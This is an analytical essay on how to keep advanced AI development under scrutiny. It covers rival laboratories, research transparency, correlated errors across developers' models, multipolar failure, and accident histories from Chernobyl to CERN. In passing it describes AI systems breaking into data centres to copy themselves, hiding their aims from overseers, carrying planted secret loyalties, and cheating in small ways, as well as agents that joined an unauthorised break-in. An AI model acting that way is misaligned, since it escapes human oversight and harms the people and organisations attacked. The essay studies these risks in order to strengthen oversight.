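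The United States later set up a permanent rival to Los Alamos inside its own government monopoly. Edward Teller believed that Los Alamos was not working hard enough on the hydrogen bomb, and he campaigned with the physicist Ernest Lawrence and the Air Force for another laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed the idea because they feared it would take talent away from Los Alamos. The commission gave in, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952, two months before Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb.

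Livermore tried more unusual designs, partly to distinguish itself. Its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and the first left part of the bomb's tower standing. But it later designed a warhead light enough for the Polaris missile, which the Navy began to carry on submarines in 1960.

Experts at each of the two laboratories now also review the other's assessments of whether ageing American warheads would still work. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so it cannot test this directly. An AI project could use two laboratories in the same way, with each looking for hidden flaws in the other's models.

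A second laboratory costs billions of dollars a year to run, and rivalry can revive the pressure to hurry. Livermore's founders wanted competition because they thought it would speed up weapons work. In an AI project with two laboratories, both teams might cut tests to win the next large training run, which is the behaviour international ownership is supposed to end. The project could reduce this danger by rewarding each team for finding faults in the other's model and letting a separate board decide when to train.

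Internal rivals also share an employer. Los Alamos and Livermore both answered to the Atomic Energy Commission and kept most of their work secret. Either could tell the commission that the other's design would fail, but neither was well placed to tell the public that the country was building too many weapons, a kind of criticism that has to come from outsiders.

### Total research transparency

Plan A would let nearly anyone outside the AI companies scrutinize their research. Under what AI Futures calls "total research transparency", the public could see almost everything a company's researchers see, including training code, model designs and experimental results. Anyone could also buy computing time and run experiments on the latest models, even while those models are being trained.

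The model weights, customers' data and parts of the training data would stay secret. Companies would do their research in special data centres, where American and Chinese monitors would make sure that they recorded their activities. Members of the public could request almost any record, and everyone would receive a copy of whatever left the building. To protect the weights, a data centre would send out only about one megabyte a second. At that rate, stealing two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, even if the thief used the whole connection.

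Ajeya Cotra supports the idea partly because of her experience with the alternative. She works at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and recently helped write a report on the risk of losing control of models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they chose before publication.

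For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the material. When the group could talk to more colleagues, those colleagues raised many considerations it had missed. Cotra thinks full transparency would let outsiders find dangers nobody had thought to ask about, and would make it very easy to check whether companies were following a rule. Researchers at rival companies could point out violations as they happened.

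She also calls full transparency a very tall order, because it would wipe out most of the companies' valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. She expects governments to settle for a more limited arrangement that relies on outside auditors. She thinks this could achieve a great deal, though anything short of full transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust the AI systems.

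The main safety objection to publishing methods is that they also help those who would cheat. A secret project with a hundredth of the computing power it needs to train a dangerous system would have enough if companies published methods that made training a hundred times more efficient. AI Futures accepts that methods would leak, and gives rough guesses of how many would leak under different rules.

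| Rule | Who sees the research | Share of methods that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Almost everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Staff and official auditors; others see edited reports | 47% |
| Strict secrecy | Staff and auditors who may not leave the site | 14% |

If these guesses are about right, ordinary secrecy would protect surprisingly little, because researchers remember methods and take them home. Only the strictest rule would make a large difference, and it would leave outside scientists almost nothing to examine. AI Futures considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects, so it prefers openness. Its plan would also limit the discovery of new methods, so that most progress came from larger training runs, which governments can detect more easily. The plan would work badly if someone still found a far more efficient method, or if governments could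 not find secret data centres.

Transparency would also change what companies want to discover. A company might build a model that reasons in a form people can't read if this made it more capable, but it would have less reason to do so if every competitor could copy the design at once. But AI Futures worries that companies might also avoid research that could make them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour, because they could not hide the results.

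An international project could publish its research too, and it would have no competitors to lose business to. But its members would face the same danger from secret projects, and some might refuse to share with non-members what they had paid for.

### Signs that a project has kept scrutiny alive

A government deciding whether to join a project, or whether to trust an inspection regime, could look for four features:

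- **Outside evaluators with access.** They should be able to examine models during training and ask open-ended questions, and the developer should not be able to choose or dismiss them. This is a weakness of current arrangements as well. OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.
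- **The right to publish.** Evaluators and staff should be able to publish findings about safety after a short review that removes only specific secrets, such as details that would help someone to steal the weights. An independent panel should settle disputes about what to remove.
- **Separate teams.** At least two should have their own leaders, budgets and computing power, use different methods, and have full access to each other's models. If one director can move all the money to a single approach, the variety may not last.
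- **Protected dissent.** Staff should be able to take concerns to member governments and an outside court without risking their jobs, clearances or freedom. A good sign would be a senior critic who had publicly opposed a training run and still worked there a year later.

MAGIC would do badly on most of these points because of its secrecy, and Forethought's draft treaty does not guarantee outside access. Brundage's plan comes closest to meeting them, partly because it would strongly protect whistleblowers, but it would concentrate the largest training runs on very few designs.

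An inspection regime would start with separate teams, but it would have to secure the other features by law. The leading companies may prefer to arrange scrutiny themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight.

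## Would AI systems from different developers check one another?

If several developers remain, the world will have several AI systems of similar strength, and some people expect these systems to limit one another. If one company's system started breaking into data centres to run copies of itself, other companies' systems could trace the break-ins, patch the software it exploited and help governments shut it down. If an international project's only system did the same, people would have no comparable system to use against it.

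Supporters of a single project worry that every additional developer is another chance for somebody to mistakenly build a system that causes a catastrophe. Governments restrict the known stocks of smallpox virus to two laboratories for a similar reason.

### One failure or five

The two arguments make different assumptions about what it takes to cause a catastrophe. Extra developers add risk if one misaligned system is enough, but reduce it if the other systems can always contain a misaligned one, because then a catastrophe happens only when every system fails.

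Suppose five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of building a system that fails badly. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 per cent. The chance that all five fail is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If any one failure is fatal, the five developers together are more than four times as dangerous as a single project with the same 5 per cent risk. If only the failure of all five is fatal, the single project is 160,000 times as dangerous as the five developers.

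That large advantage of having five developers depends on their systems failing independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent systems fail together because they share a flaw. In 2011 a single tsunami knocked out the backup power for five of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, although each reactor had more than one generator.

Now suppose that half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw, such as a training method that they all use. There is a 2.5 per cent chance that this flaw ruins all five systems, and each developer has a further 2.5 per cent chance of failing on its own. If *c* is the shared risk, *u* is each developer's separate risk and *n* is the number of developers, then:

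- the chance that at least one system fails is 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *u*)ⁿ
- the chance that all of them fail is *c* + (1 − *c*)*u*ⁿ

These come to about 14 per cent and 2.5 per cent. The table gives results for other amounts of sharing, and adds a column for the case where a catastrophe happens when the failed systems outnumber the rest.

| Share of each developer's risk that is common to all | At least one fails | At least three fail | All five fail |
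|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
| A tenth | 21% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Half | 14% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If five developers each have a 5 per cent risk of failure, the chance that all five fail is 3 in 10 million if their risks are independent, but 1 in 200 if even a tenth of the risk is shared. A sixth developer using the same method would barely reduce that chance, because it would have the same flaw. If half the risk is shared, five developers are at best twice as safe as one. An international project could match them if not having to race let it cut its risk from 5 per cent to 2.5.

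Much of the shared risk is probably misalignment from ignorance, since no laboratory can use a method that nobody has discovered. Mistakes made in haste should vary more between companies, but two companies can still make the same one. For example, Google and Anthropic both accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to the scoring process.

The number of failures it takes to cause a catastrophe depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending. If a misaligned system needs months to gather money and computers, the others have time to notice and respond. But if it can help release an engineered virus, four well-behaved systems may only be able to help design a vaccine after people start dying. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives this as one reason not to rely on a balance among AI systems. He adds that the balance among humans has sometimes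 nearly failed, when a few historical figures came close to taking over the world.

The systems may not stay equally strong either. Forethought worries that once AI automates AI research, the leading project could improve so quickly that nobody could challenge it. If the leader's system then went wrong, four weaker ones might do little to check it.

### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

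Software engineers have long hoped to get reliable results by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers did not communicate, yet their programs failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been statistically independent.

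In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding tools from several companies. They ran each program on a million cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of these cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common error was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

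Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 cases on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 cases, and the worst group failed 419. Voting eliminated errors that only one program in a group made, but not those that two of them shared. None of the 11 programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed any cases, so one company's product can avoid a flaw that several others have.

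In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They estimated that voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement in reliability that would have been possible if the programs failed independently, or 24 per cent if all five came from the same model. Errors overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem permitted. This is discouraging, because people would most need one AI system to catch another's mistake in unusual situations.

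Models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

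Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead even unrelated models. But having different developers made surprisingly little difference. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the smaller set, and 7 points more often in the larger one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between models of the same family and models of different families.

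Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more accurate models from different developers made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on about 81 per cent of questions, so their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Kim and colleagues found the same trend.

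Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The kind of task may explain the difference, because there are far more ways to get a program wrong than a multiple-choice question. These experiments therefore leave it unclear whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve, but none showed that the errors were independent.

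Shared mistakes matter most when one model has to judge another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41 per cent against Llama's 51). A person who sees only the marks can't tell a shared error from a correct answer. The Gradient Institute warns that when every system fails in the same way, it can look as though several checks have succeeded.

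*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models from different developers make similar errors because the developers train on much of the same internet text, use human ratings in similar ways and rely on the same basic architecture. It found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. Those figures probably overstate the models' common flaws, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

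### From wrong answers to wrong aims

Two models can make the same mistake about geometry and still have different aims. *Utility Engineering* (2025) provides the closest evidence about aims. It estimated how much models valued different outcomes and found that larger models had more similar values, even across different kinds of model. The paper suggests that similar training text is the main cause. If so, a harmful value could reach every developer's system in the same way as a harmless one.

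Models from different companies still behave differently in ways that affect safety, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when they tested each other's models in 2025. Nobody has measured how much of the misalignment risk is common to all developers, so the figure of one half is only an illustration. But the evidence from ordinary errors makes a figure close to zero hard to defend.

Well-meant rules could increase that figure. Suppose an inspection regime required every developer to use the best known alignment method. This would protect against careless companies, but if the method had a hidden flaw, every system would have it. Plan A could have a similar effect, because dozens of companies could copy one another's published research, though publication would also let many more people look for the flaw.

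Inspectors could reduce this danger by requiring a result, such as reasoning that people can read, and letting developers choose how to achieve it. Research funders could also help by supporting safety techniques that are unlikely to fail in the same circumstances as the leading ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) urges researchers to favour such techniques.

Inspectors could also measure how different the models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this by compressing two models' answers together. The more structure the answers share, the smaller the compressed file. After adjusting for the answers' length and the characters in them, the researchers used the measure to choose varied groups of five from 38 models. When these groups voted on test questions, they gave about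 a tenth fewer wrong answers than groups of equally capable models. The gain is modest, but the method needs only the models' outputs, so an inspector could use it without seeing any company's secrets.

### Would a balance among AI systems protect people?

A balance among AI systems could last without doing people any good. If five systems were misaligned in five different ways, each might stop the others from taking over, but none would be acting for humans. They might also lose less by bargaining than by fighting. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, rival European powers of roughly similar strength agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African delegates present.

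Variety can therefore help one system catch another's mistakes, as long as the two don't make the same ones. It can protect people from a takeover only if at least one strong system also remains aligned with them.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how people might lose control even if no single system was mainly to blame. In one story, companies buy software that can do most of a manager's work. Companies that automate more make deals faster, so the others have to follow. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. Countries that regulate them strictly lose business to countries that don't, and company boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people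 need to survive.

Critch then changes the order of events. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate and keep up with the new companies. Each version ends the same way, because competition rewards whichever company hands the next decision to software. Shutting down or correcting one company's system would not help much, since another company would take its place.

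Critics reply that the systems in this story must be misaligned, because a system that served its shareholders would not let them run out of water. They also think that looking after people would cost an automated company very little, so competition need not end it. Critch answers that a board might keep telling its system to consult it less, because consultation slowed the company down, while wishing that every other board would stop doing the same. The system would be following its instructions, but people would have less control after each one.

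The story is speculative, and governments would have to fail for a long time before it reached its end. But it describes a danger that several equally strong systems would do nothing to prevent and may make worse. International ownership would not fully prevent it either, because a single project could end competition among developers and still sell its system to thousands of competing companies. Preventing this kind of failure would take agreements that limit how much control companies hand over to AI, whoever builds it.

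In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam (2026) makes a more hopeful case for variety. He compares a world where almost everyone has access to powerful AI with one where a single extremely powerful AI belongs to whoever built it first. He expects accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects in the first world, but points out that printing, telephones and the internet also caused harm and improved life overall. In his view, variety makes societies resilient and prevents tyranny, so anyone who wants a single AI must provide extremely strong evidence for it.

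His historical argument is strongest on the concentration of human power, which is also Forethought's main objection to a merger. It is weaker on misalignment. Amodei points out that humans vary enormously, while AI companies largely share their training and alignment techniques, so those techniques may fail everywhere at once. The history of societies of very different people may be a poor guide to a world of similar AI systems. Societies also recovered from accidents caused by earlier technologies, but they might not recover from a catastrophe caused by a single AI system.

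Naam also writes that the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. The Hugging Face break-in that summer was a real case of AI systems attacking a company without permission, though it was far from a takeover. One of his readers objected that variety isn't good in itself, and gave a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a counterexample.

An international project would also differ from the world Naam rejects, because it would answer to several governments and might train more than one system. His argument is therefore stronger against a single company winning the race than against joint ownership in general.

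### Could one project train several systems?

Many copies of one model would provide almost no check on one another. According to Tieman and Markou, few of the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in refused. A project that wanted its systems to limit one another would have to make them genuinely different.

The cheapest way to build five systems would be to do the expensive first stage of training once and then give five copies different further training. But any flaw from the first stage would remain in all five. The project could instead train each system from the beginning, starting from different random weights. This alone might not make the systems very different. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) found that larger models trained this way came to make more similar predictions than smaller ones, and did so sooner. The similarity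 was mostly in predictions of common words, and predictions of some other words differed more at the end of training than at the start.

The project could get more variety by using different training text, alignment methods and model designs. Goel and colleagues suspect that a new design alone may not be enough. Five full training runs would also have to share a fixed amount of computing power, so each system would get only a fifth of it. The project's best system would then be weaker, and an outside rival could catch up more easily.

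Separate companies might not provide much more variety than this. Amodei expects that training costs may leave the world with very few base models, from which developers derive all the others. Companies also copy one another's successes, and Kim and colleagues found that having different owners reduced shared errors only slightly. A project that deliberately made its systems different could therefore have at least as much technical variety as a market.

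An international project would find it harder to reproduce separate decisions. The larger of Anthropic's scoring errors affected three of its models because one company trained them all. If an international project used the same tools and training tasks for five systems, one mistake could spoil all five. A corrupt official could do worse by giving every system the same secret loyalty. Separate companies can also make mistakes or be corrupted, but someone who wanted to corrupt five companies' systems would have to infiltrate all five.

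People would also have trouble using one of the project's systems to check another if the project's managers were the problem. If one system showed signs of hiding its aims and the director had staked the project's budget on it, the director could keep the other four from examining it or dismiss their warnings as errors. Managers at a separate company would have nothing to lose by publishing a warning from their own system.

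The project could give each founding state its own team, data centre and training method. No single director could then silence every warning, and no single official could easily corrupt all five systems. But each team would have a reason to get ahead of the others, and a state that left the project could take a working frontier system with it.

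## The safety record of large public projects

Supporters of an international AI project expect it to be more careful than a company because it would have no competitors. Past public projects offer some evidence on this. The Soviet state ran its nuclear power stations without competition, NASA was the only American organisation that could put people into orbit, and European governments have jointly built rockets and particle accelerators. All of them had serious accidents, and engineers had known for years about the dangers that led to the worst ones.

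### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 could speed up by itself. The water that cooled the core also absorbed some of the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction. Steam absorbs fewer, so when more water boiled, the reaction could speed up and boil still more.

The emergency shutdown could make this worse. Operators slow a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. In this design, graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, hung below each rod. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived.

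Engineers at Ignalina in Lithuania, which had the same type of reactor, discovered this flaw in 1983. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a group of experts who advise the agency, the chief designer told the other plants about the flaw and said the design would change, but he changed nothing. His organisation also planned to stop operators from raising the rods all the way. It never imposed the rule, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people thought the conditions that made the flaw dangerous would never occur.

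The Chernobyl accident occurred during a test of one of the plant's turbines. The operators meant to run the test with the reactor at 700 megawatts but could only get it to 200, so they changed the plan on the spot. By then they had raised almost all the control rods. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated how much control the remaining rods gave them, but each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes, and the operators did not know how much the result mattered for safety. Soon after the test began, the rods started to descend and the power surged. Experts could not be certain that the rods caused the surge, but thought they had probably been decisive.

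A reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's had an accident near Leningrad in 1975 that revealed similar weaknesses, but secrecy kept the Chernobyl operators from learning what had caused it.

Soviet secrecy about Chernobyl also misled outsiders after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed the operators almost entirely and did not mention the flaw in the control rods. The IAEA's experts found this account plausible and repeated much of it. Some Western analysts then could not reproduce the power surge in their calculations without another cause, and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the flaw in 1987. In their 1992 report, the IAEA's experts shifted much of the blame to the designers and regulators. They noted, for example, that no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, though they still faulted the operators for improvising.

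The Soviet regulator had approved the basic design even though it failed to meet many of the country's own requirements. The regulator was not independent and could not resist the pressure to produce electricity. That pressure came from the state's production targets, since the plants had no competitors.

After the accident, the IAEA's experts coined the term "safety culture". *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that, as an overriding priority, nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". In practice, managers have to put safety ahead of production and schedules when they conflict. The experts expected every organisation to reply that it already did this, so they added a list of questions for checking. But anyone can diagnose a poor safety culture after an accident. The term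 is more useful when it leads to something an outsider can check beforehand, such as whether anyone has ever delayed a project over a safety concern and kept their job.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Since 1982, NASA had classified the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a flight damaged a second ring meant to hold if the first one failed, the booster manager formally restricted further launches, but then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

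The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that the rings might not seal in the cold. The company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it while their engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation, the engineers' continuing opposition or the six waivers. A NASA project manager testified that he had decided not to pass the concern on to them.

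NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the joint and created a new safety office at headquarters. But it did not give that office direct authority over safety staff elsewhere, and most of the funding for those staff's work still came from the programmes they were supposed to check.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how NASA had come to accept such strikes. The original design required that the tank shed no foam, yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight. Large pieces had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier missions. Each time the shuttle returned safely, managers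 became more confident that foam was only a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept events that are not supposed to happen.

Those safe returns were weak evidence that losing foam was safe. If each loss had a one in seven chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of six harmless losses in a row would still be (6/7)⁶, or about 40 per cent. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a model that cheats in small ways. If the first six incidents do no damage, staff may treat the seventh as routine.

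In October 2002, foam tore the insulation on one of the shuttle Atlantis's boosters. Managers asked for an explanation but let the deadline slip until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's. During that flight, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers asked who wanted the pictures instead of why, and they expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger before they would try to get any. Safety staff attended the meetings but hardly spoke. NASA later calculated that the crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February, which might have been long enough for Atlantis to rescue them.

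NASA was under schedule pressure before both accidents, but not because a rival was about to overtake it. Before Challenger, the United States relied on the shuttle for most of its launches, and the presidential commission concluded that this had created "a relentless pressure" to fly more often. A monopoly can therefore cause haste, because its customers have no other supplier. By the time of the Columbia accident in 2003, the space race had been over for more than a decade, and the shuttle's budget had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power. The White House and Congress doubted that NASA could build the International Space Station on time, so the agency promised to launch an important section by 19 February 2004, which would have required ten flights in less than 16 months.

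### Ariane 5

European governments developed the Ariane 5 rocket together through the European Space Agency. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, it veered off course and broke up after about 40 seconds, but nobody was hurt.

Ariane 5 carried two identical units that measured its position and motion, so that one could take over if the other failed. Most of their software came from the earlier Ariane 4. It converted a measurement related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4 never went fast enough early in its flight to exceed that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as quickly, so the number became too large and the backup unit shut down. The main unit failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later and sent error data, which the rocket's computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles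 to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The faulty calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that they could restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown more easily, which they had done only once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but engineers left it in because they did not want to change software that worked.

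According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer and partly because they believed the other three would stay within safe limits. Several project partners made this decision together. They also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The project had planned to include the real units in its full simulations but dropped this plan in 1992. A ground test with simulated flight data would have revealed the fault.

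Joint control did not help here, and it may have hurt. The European Space Agency had delegated management to the French space agency, as ESA's *Flight 501 failure first information* noted, and the work passed through several layers of contractors. Every major partner and some outside experts took part in the reviews, and all of them missed the problem. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board said the reasons for leaving the variables unprotected were hard to find among so many documents. It recommended clearer lines of authority between the partners, and outside reviewers who would examine the arguments themselves instead of confirming that somebody had done the checks.

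AI developers also reuse what worked before. A project might train a new model with the same safety methods as the last one and watch it with the same monitor. If the new model can do something its predecessor could not, such as reason at length without writing anything down, the old test results may no longer apply. Adding a second copy of the monitor would not help, because it would miss whatever the first one missed, just as both units on Ariane 5 failed from the same software error.

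### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the model for many AI proposals, has a better record. Its Large Hadron Collider sends particles around a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva and smashes them together. When the first beam went round on 10 September 2008, seven of the ring's eight sectors were ready to run at a beam energy of 5 TeV, but the other had reached only 4 TeV (Evans 2008, *LHC Status Report*).

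Nine days later, while engineers were testing that last sector without a beam, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed. About six tonnes of liquid helium, which keeps the magnets cold, escaped into the tunnel with enough force to break anchors in the concrete floor. Physics World's *LHC report confirms electrical fault* (2008) reported that up to 29 magnets needed repair, and CERN eventually removed 53. Nobody was hurt, because CERN's rules kept people out of the tunnel during such tests.

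CERN (2008) announced the accident the next day, named the likely cause and expected repairs to take at least two months. It published an analysis in October and a fuller one in December. By October, CERN had moved the expected restart to spring 2009, according to CERN Courier's *Incident in sector 3-4 of the LHC* (2008). The LHC restarted in November 2009, after CERN added valves to release helium safely and a more sensitive system for detecting bad connections.

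CERN then ran the collider at half its intended energy because other connections might also have been weak. It accepted this limit even though Fermilab, an American laboratory, was also searching for the Higgs boson. CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs in July 2012, while the collider was still running at reduced energy. It afterwards shut the collider down for about two years to rework more than 10,000 connections.

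This is good evidence that an intergovernmental project can accept a long delay, even when it has a rival. But CERN had an easier choice than an AI project would have. Another accident would have wrecked its own machine, and no government was counting on the Higgs boson by a certain date. An AI project that sold services to its members and shared the profits would have customers waiting, as NASA did.

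CERN also had to answer fears that the collisions might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a tiny black hole that grew. It commissioned a safety review in 2003 and an update in 2008. Most of the physicists who wrote the update worked at CERN, though a committee of outside scientists examined it. The update's main argument was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years and have produced far more collisions than the collider would, without harming the planet.

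Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Two physicists answered by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even the fast black holes. Astronomers can see that very old stars of these types still exist.

The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg argued that when experts calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, the chance that they have made a mistake may be much larger than the risk they calculated. If reviewers put a risk at one in a billion but one such review in a thousand contains a serious error, the probability of error matters far more than the calculated risk. CERN's reviewers could reduce this worry by relying on observations as well as theory, because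 similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. An AI project would have no comparable natural record of highly capable AI systems.

### Companies have similar accidents

Private companies have also ignored warnings. In April 2010 BP was drilling a well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon rig. The work was nearly six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget. On 20 April the crew tested whether cement had sealed the well. Pressure built up in the drill pipe when it should have stayed at zero, but they accepted a theory that explained the reading away. BP had sent home a team that could have checked the cement. Gas reached the rig that evening and exploded, killing 11 people.

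Competition played a clearer part in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing had hurried to match a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. The pilots' manuals did not describe the aircraft's new flight-control software, which could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to such an error in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the American regulator. After the first crash, the regulator estimated that there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nothing changed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

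| Accident | Who was in charge | What people knew beforehand | Pressure to carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Soviet state | Designers knew of the rod flaw | Electricity production |
| Challenger | NASA | Engineers knew the seals were failing | Demand for more launches |
| Columbia | NASA | Managers knew that foam hit the shuttle | Space station deadline |
| Ariane 5 | European governments, through the French space agency | Engineers knew the variable was unprotected but thought it safe | Reluctance to change working software |
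| Large Hadron Collider | CERN | Nobody had found the bad connection | Interest in first results |
| Deepwater Horizon | BP and its contractors | The crew saw the abnormal pressure | Delay and cost |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | A test pilot had reported the danger | Competition with Airbus |

The public and private accidents look much alike. In most of them, somebody had the relevant information, and the people in charge had a reason to carry on. Publicly owned projects didn't need to make a profit and sometimes had no rivals, but deadlines and budgets gave the people running them other reasons to continue.

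### What the safer projects did differently

Some public bodies have much better records. By 2003, the US Navy's reactor programme had operated nuclear-powered ships for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with this programme and with SUBSAFE, the Navy programme that certifies that submarines can survive flooding. The Navy set up SUBSAFE two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963.

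In both programmes, the people responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a safety requirement themselves and must ask a separate technical authority. NASA's shuttle managers, by contrast, controlled the schedule, the budget and the waivers, so the same people who had to meet a deadline could decide that a known fault was acceptable. An AI project could copy the Navy by giving the sole power to approve exceptions to its safety rules to one office that is not responsible for when the next model is finished.

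The Navy's reactor programme also looks for disagreement, and its managers have to criticise a proposal themselves if nobody else objects. The director serves for at least eight years, long enough to see the results of earlier decisions. Since 1996 the programme had taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the Challenger accident, while NASA had no comparable training based on its own disasters. Engineers who worked on Columbia told investigators that they had kept quiet partly because they feared ridicule.

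Outside review can help if the reviewers can do their own work. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation, uses its own engineers and laboratories to check US Air Force rockets from design to launch. Rockets that it checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. These figures come from the corporation's own briefing, and the two groups probably differed in other ways, such as how many rockets were new designs. Still, its engineers had far more to work with than Ariane's reviewers, who relied largely on documents that hid the weak point.

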